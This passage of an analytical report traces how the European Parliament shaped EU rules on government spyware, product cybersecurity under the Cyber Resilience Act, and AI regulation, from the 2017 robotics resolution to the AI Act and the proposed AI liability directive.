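Part of the European Media Freedom Act comes closest to the law that MEPs wanted. The Commission proposed the act in September 2022, while the inquiry was under way. The proposal barred governments from putting spyware on journalists' devices, with exceptions decided case by case for national security or to investigate serious crimes such as terrorism and murder, according to a POLITICO report reposted by Rustavi 2, a Georgian broadcaster.

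Governments, led by France, wanted a much broader exemption for national security, and the Council added one to its position in June 2023. MEPs opposed it in the trilogues. The final law, adopted in April 2024, omits that exemption and includes only a general statement that it respects member states' responsibilities under the treaties. A judge or another independent authority must normally approve the use of spyware in advance. The ban has applied since August 2025.

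The Commission wrote the first version of this clause before PEGA had reported, so the recommendation cannot have caused it. The Parliament contributed by keeping the Council's exemption out, which it could do because the law needed its agreement. The clause still protects only journalists and people connected with them, whereas many of the known targets were politicians, lawyers and activists, as Evin Incir, a Swedish Socialist, complained in the 2025 debate.

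### Paragon, and a hack inside the inquiry

In early 2025 a new scandal broke in Italy over Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, another Israeli company. Sandro Ruotolo, an Italian Socialist MEP, cited figures from Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, of 61 infected phones, including seven Italian ones, across 17 European countries. By June Citizen Lab had confirmed attacks on journalists. Italy's parliamentary committee for the intelligence services investigated, and MEPs interpreted its report differently. Stefano Cavedagna, of the governing party, said it cleared the government of spying on journalists. Leoluca Orlando, a Green, said it showed the government had in effect authorised spying on people who rescue migrants at sea. Both could be right, since they were talking about different targets.

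In reply to a written question from Ruotolo, the Commission said that illegal use of spyware was unacceptable. Commissioners had given MEPs much the same answer since 2021. In its *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called for the "long-overdue" communication.

In the summer of 2026 Citizen Lab revealed that someone had used Pegasus against the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and left-wing MEP who was a substitute member of the PEGA inquiry committee. The attack came in October 2022, ten days before the committee's visit to Cyprus and Greece, while members were discussing the draft report by text message and email. Pegasus was on the phone again in March 2023, as members negotiated the final version. Apple had sent Kouloglou three warnings, but he did not recall seeing them.

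Citizen Lab did not name the government responsible, but it found no sign that it was Greece and knew of no evidence that Greece had bought Pegasus. The first attack came from an email address that Citizen Lab had previously linked to spying on exiled Russian and Belarusian journalists and activists in Europe. NSO Group's licences limit where a customer may use Pegasus, and the phone was infected in both Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had permission to use it in several EU countries.

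Popa (2026) reported in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* that campaigners and MEPs had again demanded action. That October a Commission spokesperson told Panagiotopoulos that the Commission was investing in ways to detect attacks on its staff's phones, but would not comment on possible legislation. According to Panagiotopoulos, von der Leyen had spoken publicly about spyware abuse in the EU only once, in July 2021.

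### Why the Commission held back

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission has repeatedly cited this limit and told MEPs that national authorities are responsible for investigating abuse. If it proposed a law on how governments use spyware, the Council, where those governments vote, would also have to approve it. According to Moritz Körner, a German Liberal MEP, authorities in 14 member states had used Pegasus. The Council normally needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states to pass a law, so those 14 governments could have blocked one. If the law concerned criminal procedure, a single government could halt the talks and refer the draft to the national leaders.

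A country's past use of Pegasus does not mean that its government would vote against regulating it. Poland's new government, which took office in December 2023, investigated its predecessor's use of the program. But the Council's position on the media law suggests that most governments wanted to keep their freedom to use spyware. In 't Veld told a panel that "they kind of like their little toy", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Her office accused the Commission of deliberately shielding governments, which nominate its members and vote on its proposals.

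The legal objection is weaker than the political one. In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled, in cases about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. Virkkunen likewise said in 2025 that governments must show that national security would suffer in the specific circumstances. The EU's directive on police data, adopted alongside the GDPR, applies when police forces use spyware, whatever the government calls the operation.

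That ruling also supports the governments on one point. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, applies when a state makes phone companies hand over data. But when a state intercepts communications directly, without the companies' help, the Court held that national law governs, subject to the rules on police data. Spyware usually intercepts communications directly, so the case for applying EU privacy law is good when the police hack a phone but much less certain when an intelligence service does.

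Mildebrath argues that the Court could still intervene where authorities repeatedly use lenient security laws to spy on opponents or journalists. Poland was a possible test case, because one of the agencies that used Pegasus there, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, is hard to distinguish from a police force. The Commission could have taken the Polish government to court without proposing a law or asking the Council. People who have been spied on cannot sue a government in the Court of Justice themselves, so they depend on the Commission or on a national judge who refers a question to the Court. MEPs asked for this kind of enforcement in 2023 and complained that November that none had followed.

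National security also does little to explain why the Commission left the trade in spyware alone. The EU has clear powers over exports and the single market, and *A Struggle for Fundamental Rights*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, recommended that EU lawmakers concentrate on them for that reason. A law on who may sell spyware, or on the trade in software flaws, would not have had to regulate intelligence services directly. The United States put NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021 and added Intellexa in 2023.

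The Commission also had its own reasons to act. Attackers had used Pegasus against Reynders, the commissioner who answered MEPs in November 2023, and at least four Commission staff. In 't Veld's draft report mentioned "some sixty detected infections" within the Commission. The Commission told her in 2022 that checks had found signs of compromise on several devices, but it has not confirmed the larger number. It responded by improving its own defences, which it could do without any government's consent.

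### What changed in the member states

National politics brought about most of the changes that followed. Poland went furthest, after voters removed the Law and Justice government in October 2023. The lower house set up its own inquiry, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former deputy justice minister over the public money that paid for Pegasus. The new government drafted a code that would give the authorities a year after an operation ended to tell people they had been under surveillance. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled that Polish surveillance law lacked sufficient safeguards.

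A committee of Poland's opposition-controlled Senate had established the main facts there before PEGA did, though it had no formal powers. The election later gave investigators access to the state's files. Maciej Wąsik, a Law and Justice MEP, said in 2025 that the post-election inquiry had found no irregularities in a year and a half, and that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had declared it illegal. Brejza replied that Wąsik had gone to prison over an unlawful undercover operation before the president pardoned him.

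Greece passed a new surveillance law in December 2022, a month after PEGA's visit, but Mildebrath could not establish whether the scandal had prompted it. The law requires prosecutors, but not a judge, to approve surveillance for national security. Targets can learn about it only after three years, and only if they ask. Two Greek intelligence officials faced criminal charges in 2023. In 2024 a senior prosecutor cleared the intelligence service and charged only private individuals, with misdemeanours, although 27 people had been targets of both the service and Predator. According to Konstantinos Arvanitis, a Greek left-wing MEP, the prosecutor called this overlap a coincidence.

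In 2023 a Spanish judge provisionally closed an investigation because the Israeli authorities would not cooperate. By November 2024 the Spanish government had announced reforms to official secrecy but not completed them. By then Hungary had amended its national security law 27 times in eight years without adopting any of the safeguards MEPs had asked for.

The Parliament had its clearest effect through a routine phone check by its own technicians, outside the formal inquiry. Androulakis took their finding to Greek prosecutors in July 2022, and within two weeks the head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide had resigned. The Parliament could offer these checks to its own members without anyone's approval, including the Commission's. It never obtained the EU Tech Lab, which would have offered them to people outside the Parliament.

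## The Cyber Resilience Act

Spyware such as Pegasus gets into phones through flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Apple and Google issue fixes when they learn of a flaw, but many makers of cheaper connected products, such as cameras, routers and toys, rarely or never did, and no general EU law required them to. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers to fix flaws in most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Commission had been working on the idea since the summer of 2020 when MEPs voted almost unanimously for such rules in June 2021. It proposed the Act 15 months after the vote, but the Parliament had less influence on the proposal than that sequence suggests. It had more influence on the terms of the final law.

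### Products without updates

Almost all software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker read data or take control. A product therefore stays secure only if its maker keeps finding flaws and sending out fixes. Buyers can rarely judge beforehand whether the maker will do this, and a manufacturer earns little from updating something it has already sold. Insecure products also harm people who never bought them. In October 2016 attackers used a network of hijacked cameras and routers, many of them still using their factory passwords, to knock Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline for hours.

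*Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2022), the European Commission's proposal for the act, cites two attacks as examples. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows to 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In 2021 attackers used Kaseya's network administration software to reach more than 1,000 companies, and a Swedish supermarket chain had to close all its 500 shops. Microsoft had issued a fix for its supported versions of Windows two months before WannaCry, but many owners had not installed it, so that attack is a better argument for automatic updates than for requiring manufacturers to write them.

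Existing EU laws covered the security of certain products, such as cars and medical devices, but not of most software. Finland introduced a security label for smart devices in 2019 and Germany followed with its own, so companies might have to follow different rules in each country.

### What manufacturers must do

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer must assess the security risks of a product before selling it and design the product to limit them. The manufacturer may not sell a product with vulnerabilities that it knows attackers could exploit, and the default settings must be secure. It must also keep a record of the product's software components, so that it can tell whether a flaw found elsewhere affects the product.

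The manufacturer must set a support period, tell buyers when it ends, and fix vulnerabilities free of charge until then. The act does not cover most online services, unless a product needs one to work.

Most manufacturers check their own compliance and put the CE mark on the product, as they do for toys and electrical goods. The act sets stricter rules for "important" products. Makers of password managers, routers and operating systems can assess themselves only if they follow recognised standards, and makers of firewalls need an outside body to assess them. National authorities police the market and can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product. They can also fine the manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR.

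Manufacturers must also report to the authorities any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that attackers are known to have used, and any severe incident that affects the security of a product, such as a break-in at the company that lets attackers tamper with its updates. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification.

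### Who asked first

The Commission took the first step. In August 2020 it launched a study of whether digital products needed cybersecurity requirements, according to *Cybersecurity in 'products'*, slides by two of its officials, Tzafalias and Sammartino. It was already preparing security rules for wireless devices under an older directive on radio equipment, and its departments had discussed those rules for more than two years.

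The governments then took a cautious position. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the cybersecurity of connected devices* (2020), approved on 2 December, stressed the importance of assessing the need for "horizontal" legislation, meaning one law for all connected devices instead of one per sector, but only "in the long-term". Two weeks later, the European Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs published a strategy, *EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2020), which promised to "consider" new horizontal rules, possibly including a duty on manufacturers to keep fixing software vulnerabilities. In a press release, *EU cybersecurity strategy paves the way for much needed rules* (2020), the European consumer organisation BEUC called such a law "long awaited", since national consumer groups had been exposing insecure products for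 years.

The Council called outright for horizontal legislation on 22 March 2021, Agence Europe reported. Tzafalias and Sammartino's slides, from the first half of that year, outlined a regulation to cover what the wireless rules left out, including wired products, components, security updates and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The slides gave no date for a proposal and marked it as still to be decided or confirmed.

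The Parliament's contribution began when Cristian-Silviu Buşoi, the Romanian chair of the industry committee, put a question to the Commission. The committee turned the question into a motion, which it backed by 76 votes to none, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote on a motion for a resolution on cybersecurity*. The full Parliament adopted the text on 10 June 2021 by 670 votes to 4, with 12 abstentions.

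MEPs wanted every connected product in the EU to be secure by design and to receive updates as soon as possible after someone discovers a flaw. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2021) "welcomed the Commission's intention" to propose a law on this, so MEPs treated the idea as the Commission's. Some MEPs thought the whole effort was late, and the European Pirates (2021), a small party that campaigns on digital rights, called the strategy "insufficient and overdue". The European Commission's *Report on implementation of the EU's Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2021), published thirteen days after the vote, listed a study and consultations on comprehensive rules as already in progress.

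In her annual speech to the Parliament on 15 September 2021, von der Leyen announced the law MEPs had asked for, a Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's formal response to their resolution is dated 6 December, according to Parltrack's *Resolution on the EU’s Cybersecurity Strategy for the Digital Decade* (2021). That was nearly six months after the vote, about twice the time allowed.

The Commission gave the Parliament little credit when it published the proposal on 15 September 2022. Where the explanatory memorandum justifies the need for an EU law, it cites a May 2022 call by the Council for common requirements by the end of the year, but not the Parliament's resolution. The resolution appears in the fifth recital, an introductory paragraph of the draft law, alongside the Commission's own strategy and two sets of Council conclusions. The Commission's press release, reproduced in EuPC's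 *New EU cybersecurity rules ensure more secure hardware and software products* (2022), traced the act to von der Leyen's speech and two Commission strategies.

Institutions seldom acknowledge pressure from others, so the lack of credit to Parliament proves little by itself. The dates are better evidence. The Commission had started its study ten months before MEPs voted, and the Council had asked for the same law in March, so the Commission would very probably have proposed the act without the resolution.

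#### Timing and scope

MEPs might still have sped up the proposal. The Commission had no public date for one before their vote, and von der Leyen announced the act three months after it. But she had other reasons to hurry. Between December 2020 and June 2021 the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, which may have affected 18,000 organisations, and of attacks on Microsoft's email servers, Ireland's health service and the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. MEPs had not asked for much speed either. The only deadline they set was 2023, for an assessment of whether software needed rules, and the Commission made a complete proposal before then.

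MEPs are more likely to have influenced the law's scope. The Council and the Commission's strategy had referred to connected devices or products, while MEPs asked the Commission to consider rules for applications, operating systems and other software as well. The largest decision in the proposal was whether to leave software sold separately from any device for later or cover all software at once. When the Commission compared these options in 2022, it chose to cover all software, in line with the MEPs' request.

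There were other reasons to cover software as well as devices, though. The 2020 study concerned digital products in general, and the SolarWinds and Kaseya attacks had gone through software, not devices. Respondents to the Commission's public consultation also rated the broadest option the most effective, at 4.08 on a scale of 1 to 5, and even manufacturers gave it 3.85. Device makers had reason to want software makers bound by the same rules, because they build other firms' software into their products.

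### From proposal to law

The Parliament gave the file to its industry committee, with Nicola Danti, an Italian Liberal, as rapporteur. According to EPRS (2022), the shadow rapporteurs included Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who is now the Commission's vice-president for technology and responsible for applying the act. The committee adopted its position in July 2023, and negotiators reached a deal with the Council that November. MEPs approved the act on 12 March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 10 October. The act took just over two years, half as long as the GDPR.

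| Subject | Commission's proposal, 2022 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | The product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever is shorter | The time people are likely to use the product, and at least five years unless they will use it for less |
| Updates | Automatic "where applicable" | Automatic by default where applicable, with a way to opt out |
| Open-source software | Exempt outside commercial activity, which could include paid technical support | Exempt unless its maker earns money from it; lighter duties for organisations that support it |
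| Who receives reports | ENISA, which forwards them to national teams | The national team and ENISA at the same time |
| Incidents to report | Any that affect a product's security | Severe ones |
| Start of reporting | 12 months after entry into force | 21 months |
| Full application | 24 months after entry into force | 36 months |

MEPs approved a text that was already a compromise with the Council, so the differences alone do not show which institution won each point, though other evidence helps for some of them.

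#### Support periods

The proposal required manufacturers to fix a product for five years at most, so a company that sold a heating controller built to last 15 years could have stopped fixing it after five. In the final law, five years is normally the minimum, and the manufacturer must set a longer period for a product that people can reasonably expect to use for longer. Each update must also stay available for at least ten years after its release. This is probably the most valuable change to the proposal for owners of long-lived products.

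Automatic updates were a priority for the Parliament. Its July 2023 position would have had security updates applied automatically whenever technically feasible, according to the Parliament's press release on the committee's vote, *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final law comes close to that and is firmer than the Commission's wording, so MEPs can reasonably take some of the credit.

#### Open-source software

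Anyone may read, change and redistribute open-source software, and volunteers write much of it. Companies build it into nearly all their products, usually without paying for it. The Commission's proposal exempted open-source software developed "outside the course of a commercial activity", but it defined commercial activity broadly. A developer who charged for technical support, or who ran a platform that made money from other services, could count as a manufacturer and have to meet all the obligations in the act.

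Developers objected strongly. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared code for the Python programming language, warned in April 2023 that it might become liable for products it had never sold or earned anything from. Other foundations complained that the Commission had not consulted them properly. They feared that volunteers would stop publishing code or block European users to avoid the risk. Supporters of broad coverage could reply that a flaw in a popular open-source component can expose thousands of products, so exempting such components would leave a large gap in the law.

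GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers keep their code, complained that the Parliament committee's text of July 2023 could still cover open-source projects that accepted regular donations from companies or let company employees approve changes to the code. MEPs had recognised the value of open-source software in their 2021 resolution, but they too found it hard to say when such software is commercial.

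The final law puts the main burden on companies that sell products containing open-source code. They must check that code and report any flaws they find to the people who maintain it. Individuals who contribute to a project they do not run have no duties, and accepting donations without seeking a profit does not make a project commercial. The law also creates a category, "open-source software stewards", for foundations and similar organisations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if they are involved in development, report exploited vulnerabilities, but the authorities cannot fine them.

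Danti said that the Parliament had "addressed the concerns of the open-source community", according to its press release on the final vote, *Cyber Resilience Act*. The result supports him, though the Council had also narrowed the Commission's definition, and open-source developers did much to explain the problem to both institutions. The settlement still leaves a difficulty, because a company must now make sure that its components are secure but has no duty to pay the volunteers who maintain them.

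#### Who learns about unfixed flaws

A report sent within 24 hours will often describe a flaw that has no fix yet. Authorities can use it to warn other users, but attackers could use it to break into the product. The Commission wanted all reports to go to ENISA, and MEPs also preferred ENISA. The governments were reluctant to give such sensitive information straight to an EU agency and wanted reports to go first to their own computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), the national units that deal with cyberattacks. Under the compromise, set out in the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the manufacturer files one report on a single platform, and it reaches ENISA and the national CSIRT at the same time. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale.

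In October 2023, during the negotiations, about 50 security specialists published an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They argued that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could use for spying. The fear of spying was plausible, as MEPs had just finished an inquiry into governments that had exploited such flaws. The negotiators kept the deadline but allowed a national team to delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. A 2026 Commission regulation sets the conditions. A delay means fewer people know about a flaw when it is most dangerous, but it relies on the judgement of the team that receives the report first, which works for a government.

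The final law widened the definition of reportable vulnerabilities and dropped minor incidents from the reporting duty. Under the proposal, a vulnerability counted as actively exploited only if someone had run malicious code on a system. The final law requires only that a malicious actor has exploited it without the owner's permission. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a security company's guide, gives the example of a faulty login that lets attackers read other users' data, which can happen without malicious code.

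### Reporting begins during a surge

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Companies had little time to practise with the reporting platform, which was not yet available on 3 September, according to Brombach. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 14 September that it was live.

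The duty took effect in a record year for software flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, since the newest models can search code for flaws far faster than people. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

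The surge should affect the reporting system less than those numbers suggest, because manufacturers have to report only flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck found that these make up about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed nearly constant. At that rate, the 2026 total would include about 1,400 exploited flaws worldwide, or around four a day. That would still be twice as many as a year earlier. The Commission had planned for a small operation, estimating in 2022 that ENISA could carry out its tasks under the act by reassigning the equivalent of four and a half full-time staff.

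Fixing flaws is harder than finding them. In a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The act's duty to issue updates matters most when attackers can also find flaws easily, but it does not yet apply.

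The Commission is more interested in simplifying the reporting than in weakening the duties. In the Digital Omnibus, which would also loosen the GDPR, it proposed building on the new platform so that companies could file in one place the incident reports that several EU laws require. That would save work for a company that now has to notify a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority separately about the same attack.

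The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They would have applied from December 2026 if the Parliament and the Council had kept the Commission's shorter transition. Companies and the bodies that write technical standards needed time to prepare, and the Parliament and the Council could not have foreseen the surge when they agreed the dates in 2023. But the extra year means that the act now requires a manufacturer whose product is under attack to tell the authorities within a day, without yet requiring it to release a fix. The duty to supply updates will never cover most products sold before December 2027, because it applies to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

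## Requests for AI laws, 2017 to 2026: the AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

MEPs asked for rules on spyware and insecure products in ordinary resolutions, but on AI they made formal requests for laws under Article 225, one in 2017 and two in October 2020. The Commission did not propose a law in response to the first. After the other two, it proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and a directive on compensation for harm caused by AI, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

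### Robots as legal persons

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. The group held ten meetings with scientists, lawyers and others (Mańko, 2017, *New laws needed for robots*). Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, drafted the resulting text. On 16 February 2017 MEPs adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*). An Article 225 request then needed 376 votes.

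In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), MEPs mainly wanted to settle who pays when a robot hurts someone. Under ordinary liability rules, a victim has to trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. MEPs argued that this would not work for a robot that learned from its own experience and behaved in ways nobody had expected. They asked the Commission to propose a directive and to choose between two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, a victim would only have to prove the damage and that the robot's malfunction caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, the person best placed to reduce the risk would be liable. Producers would have to insure their robots, much as car owners insure their cars, and a fund would compensate victims not covered by insurance.

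MEPs also asked for an EU register of advanced robots and wanted each of these robots to carry a "black box" to record its decisions. They asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. An annexed charter included a code of ethics for engineers and advised designers to build in kill switches. Some passages anticipated later worries about frontier AI. MEPs wanted humans to keep control of intelligent machines "at all times" and noted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

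The most disputed idea, listed last among the options for the Commission to study, was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, so they can own property and be sued. An electronic person with its own insurance fund would likewise give victims someone to sue when no human was at fault. But a robot has only the money that people set aside for it. Another option would have let manufacturers limit their liability by paying into such a fund, so the two together could have capped what a company owed for a dangerous product. The same resolution said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

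Several MEPs attacked the idea of electronic personality in the debate before the vote, according to the Polish edition of the proceedings, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal, called it "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal who later became the EU's foreign policy chief, thought that both strict liability and electronic personality would take too much responsibility away from users. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create such a status, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), a legal blog at Utrecht University. More than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and medicine signed it. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said it could breach human rights, Euronews (2018) reported.

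### What the Commission took up

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, replied to MEPs in the 2017 debate without promising a law. He said that existing rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission needed to consult more widely before deciding whether new ones were necessary. In a plan for the data economy published the month before, the Commission had committed to assessing whether its product liability rules suited autonomous systems.

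The European Commission published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. It mentions the Parliament's recommendations alongside the national leaders' October 2017 request for "a European approach to artificial intelligence". The Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and, by mid-2019, guidance on the product liability rules and a report on gaps in the law. It also raised its spending on AI research by around 70 percent, to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. It did not propose the directive, the register, the agency or compulsory insurance.

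The Commission took up the subjects MEPs had raised, ethics and liability, but chose milder measures. Its ethics guidelines of 2019 were voluntary, and its review of liability had started before the vote. Experts it had appointed concluded in November 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality. MEPs may have helped to put AI on the Commission's agenda, since their parliament was among the first to take a position on it, but the national leaders' request probably mattered at least as much.

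### The pledge of 2019 and the requests of 2020

When Ursula von der Leyen sought the Commission presidency in July 2019, she promised AI legislation within her first 100 days to set out "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications of artificial intelligence" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, 2019). Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* noted that her commissioners' hearings had revealed little about what the legislation would contain, which fitted rumours that it would have fairly little substance.

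She took office that December, so the 100 days ended in March 2020. In February the Commission published a white paper on AI and a report on safety and liability, which JD Supra's *Changing the safety and liability rules* describes, but it proposed no legislation. The white paper did outline a law under which developers of "high-risk" AI would have to meet binding requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission would identify high-risk AI by its sector and how people used it.

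MEPs voted on three resolutions on 20 October 2020, eight months after the white paper:

- Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted a request for a law on the ethics of AI, which passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.
- Axel Voss, who had drafted the Parliament's 2011 resolution on data protection, drafted a request for a law on liability, which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.
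- Stéphane Séjourné, a French Liberal, drafted an ordinary resolution on intellectual property, which passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. It opposed giving AI legal personality and held that works created by AI alone should not receive copyright protection.

MEPs attached the full text of a regulation to each of the two requests, so readers can compare what MEPs wanted with what the Commission proposed. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, six months after the vote and within the year it had to respond.

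| Subject | MEPs' draft on ethics, October 2020 | Commission's AI Act proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, medical treatment, automated driving, election campaigns and autonomous military systems, among others | Recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, among others, and AI in products that already needed outside safety checks; no elections or military uses |
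| Main duties | Human oversight, safety, transparency, fairness and environmental protection | Human oversight, accuracy, security, documentation and sound training data; environmental goals left to voluntary codes |
| Checks on high-risk systems | By national authorities | Mostly by the developers themselves |
| People harmed | A right to seek redress | No right to complain or seek redress |

The proposal also banned a few practices outright, such as "social scoring" by public authorities, in which a government rates people on their behaviour.

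When the Commission presented the act, it said that it had taken the Parliament's request into account, in line with von der Leyen's promise to answer such requests with legislation. But it had already announced its plan for binding rules on high-risk AI when MEPs voted, and their draft followed much of the same approach. It would almost certainly have proposed the act without them. MEPs had more influence afterwards, when they amended the proposal. The final law covers AI meant to influence elections, which the Parliament added, and lets people complain to the authorities, which both the Parliament and the Council wanted.

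### How general-purpose models got into the act

The Commission's proposal regulated an AI system according to its intended purpose, such as choosing between job applicants. This approach does not work well for a model that can write, translate and program, because it has no single purpose. A small company that used such a model to build recruitment software would have had to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, including those on training data it had never seen, while the large company that trained the model might have had no duties. The problem was already visible in 2021, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose text model, in 2020.

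Governments addressed the gap before MEPs did. The Council's presidency suggested a first article on general-purpose AI in November 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details in a later act.

The Parliament was still negotiating its position, so its two rapporteurs, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian Liberal Dragoș Tudorache, had time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, MEPs adopted a text that placed duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. These makers would have to register their models in an EU database, involve independent experts in testing, and identify and reduce risks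 to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

#### The compromise of December 2023

Talks nearly collapsed over these duties in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted the act to regulate uses of AI and let model makers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They feared that binding rules would hold back European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American companies. MEPs replied that a company using a model cannot fix a dangerous ability built into it, and that only the model's maker can test it properly.

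France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. MEPs could block it too, and both sides wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024. The Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council sought a compromise that would put heavier duties on only the most capable models.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Under the final act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more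 than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that very few models had reached when the negotiators chose it. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply.

MEPs obtained binding duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the heavier duties apply to far fewer models than their June text had covered. The three governments secured a high threshold for those heavier duties and a role for codes of practice. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the paperwork. In the same talks, MEPs gave up the complete ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places that they had adopted in June.

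As in 2017, MEPs had wanted an independent EU body to help supervise AI, but the act gave supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. MEPs approved the act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

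The rules for general-purpose models are the clearest case of MEPs changing EU law on advanced AI. They did it by amending a bill that the Commission had put forward for other reasons, not by making a formal request. The Council's 2022 text might have led to some duties anyway. But by November 2023 the three largest member states no longer wanted binding duties, and without the Parliament they would probably have kept them out of the law.

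### A directive on proving harm

The AI Act sets rules for companies to make AI safer but does not give victims compensation. Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to sue under national law and prove fault. The claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the claimant suffered damage and that the breach caused it. AI makes causation especially hard to prove. Suppose a developer of recruitment software failed to check its training data for bias, and the software rejected a qualified applicant. The applicant might be able to prove the failure but not that it led to the rejection, because the software gives a score without explaining it.

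Voss's request of October 2020 would have removed the need to prove fault for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, 23 months after the vote and 11 months after the deadline for a proposal. The directive would instead have made it easier for victims to prove their claims.

| Subject | MEPs' draft on liability, October 2020 | Commission's proposal, September 2022 |
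|---|---|---|
| Form | A regulation, with the same rules everywhere | A directive that adjusts national rules |
| High-risk AI | Strict liability for the operator, who runs the system | Liability only for fault, with easier proof |
| Other AI | Operator liable unless it proves that it took due care | Liability only for fault; easier proof of causation if a court finds the normal proof excessively difficult |
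| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for damage to property and some economic loss | No maximum |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk AI | The Commission to reconsider after five years |

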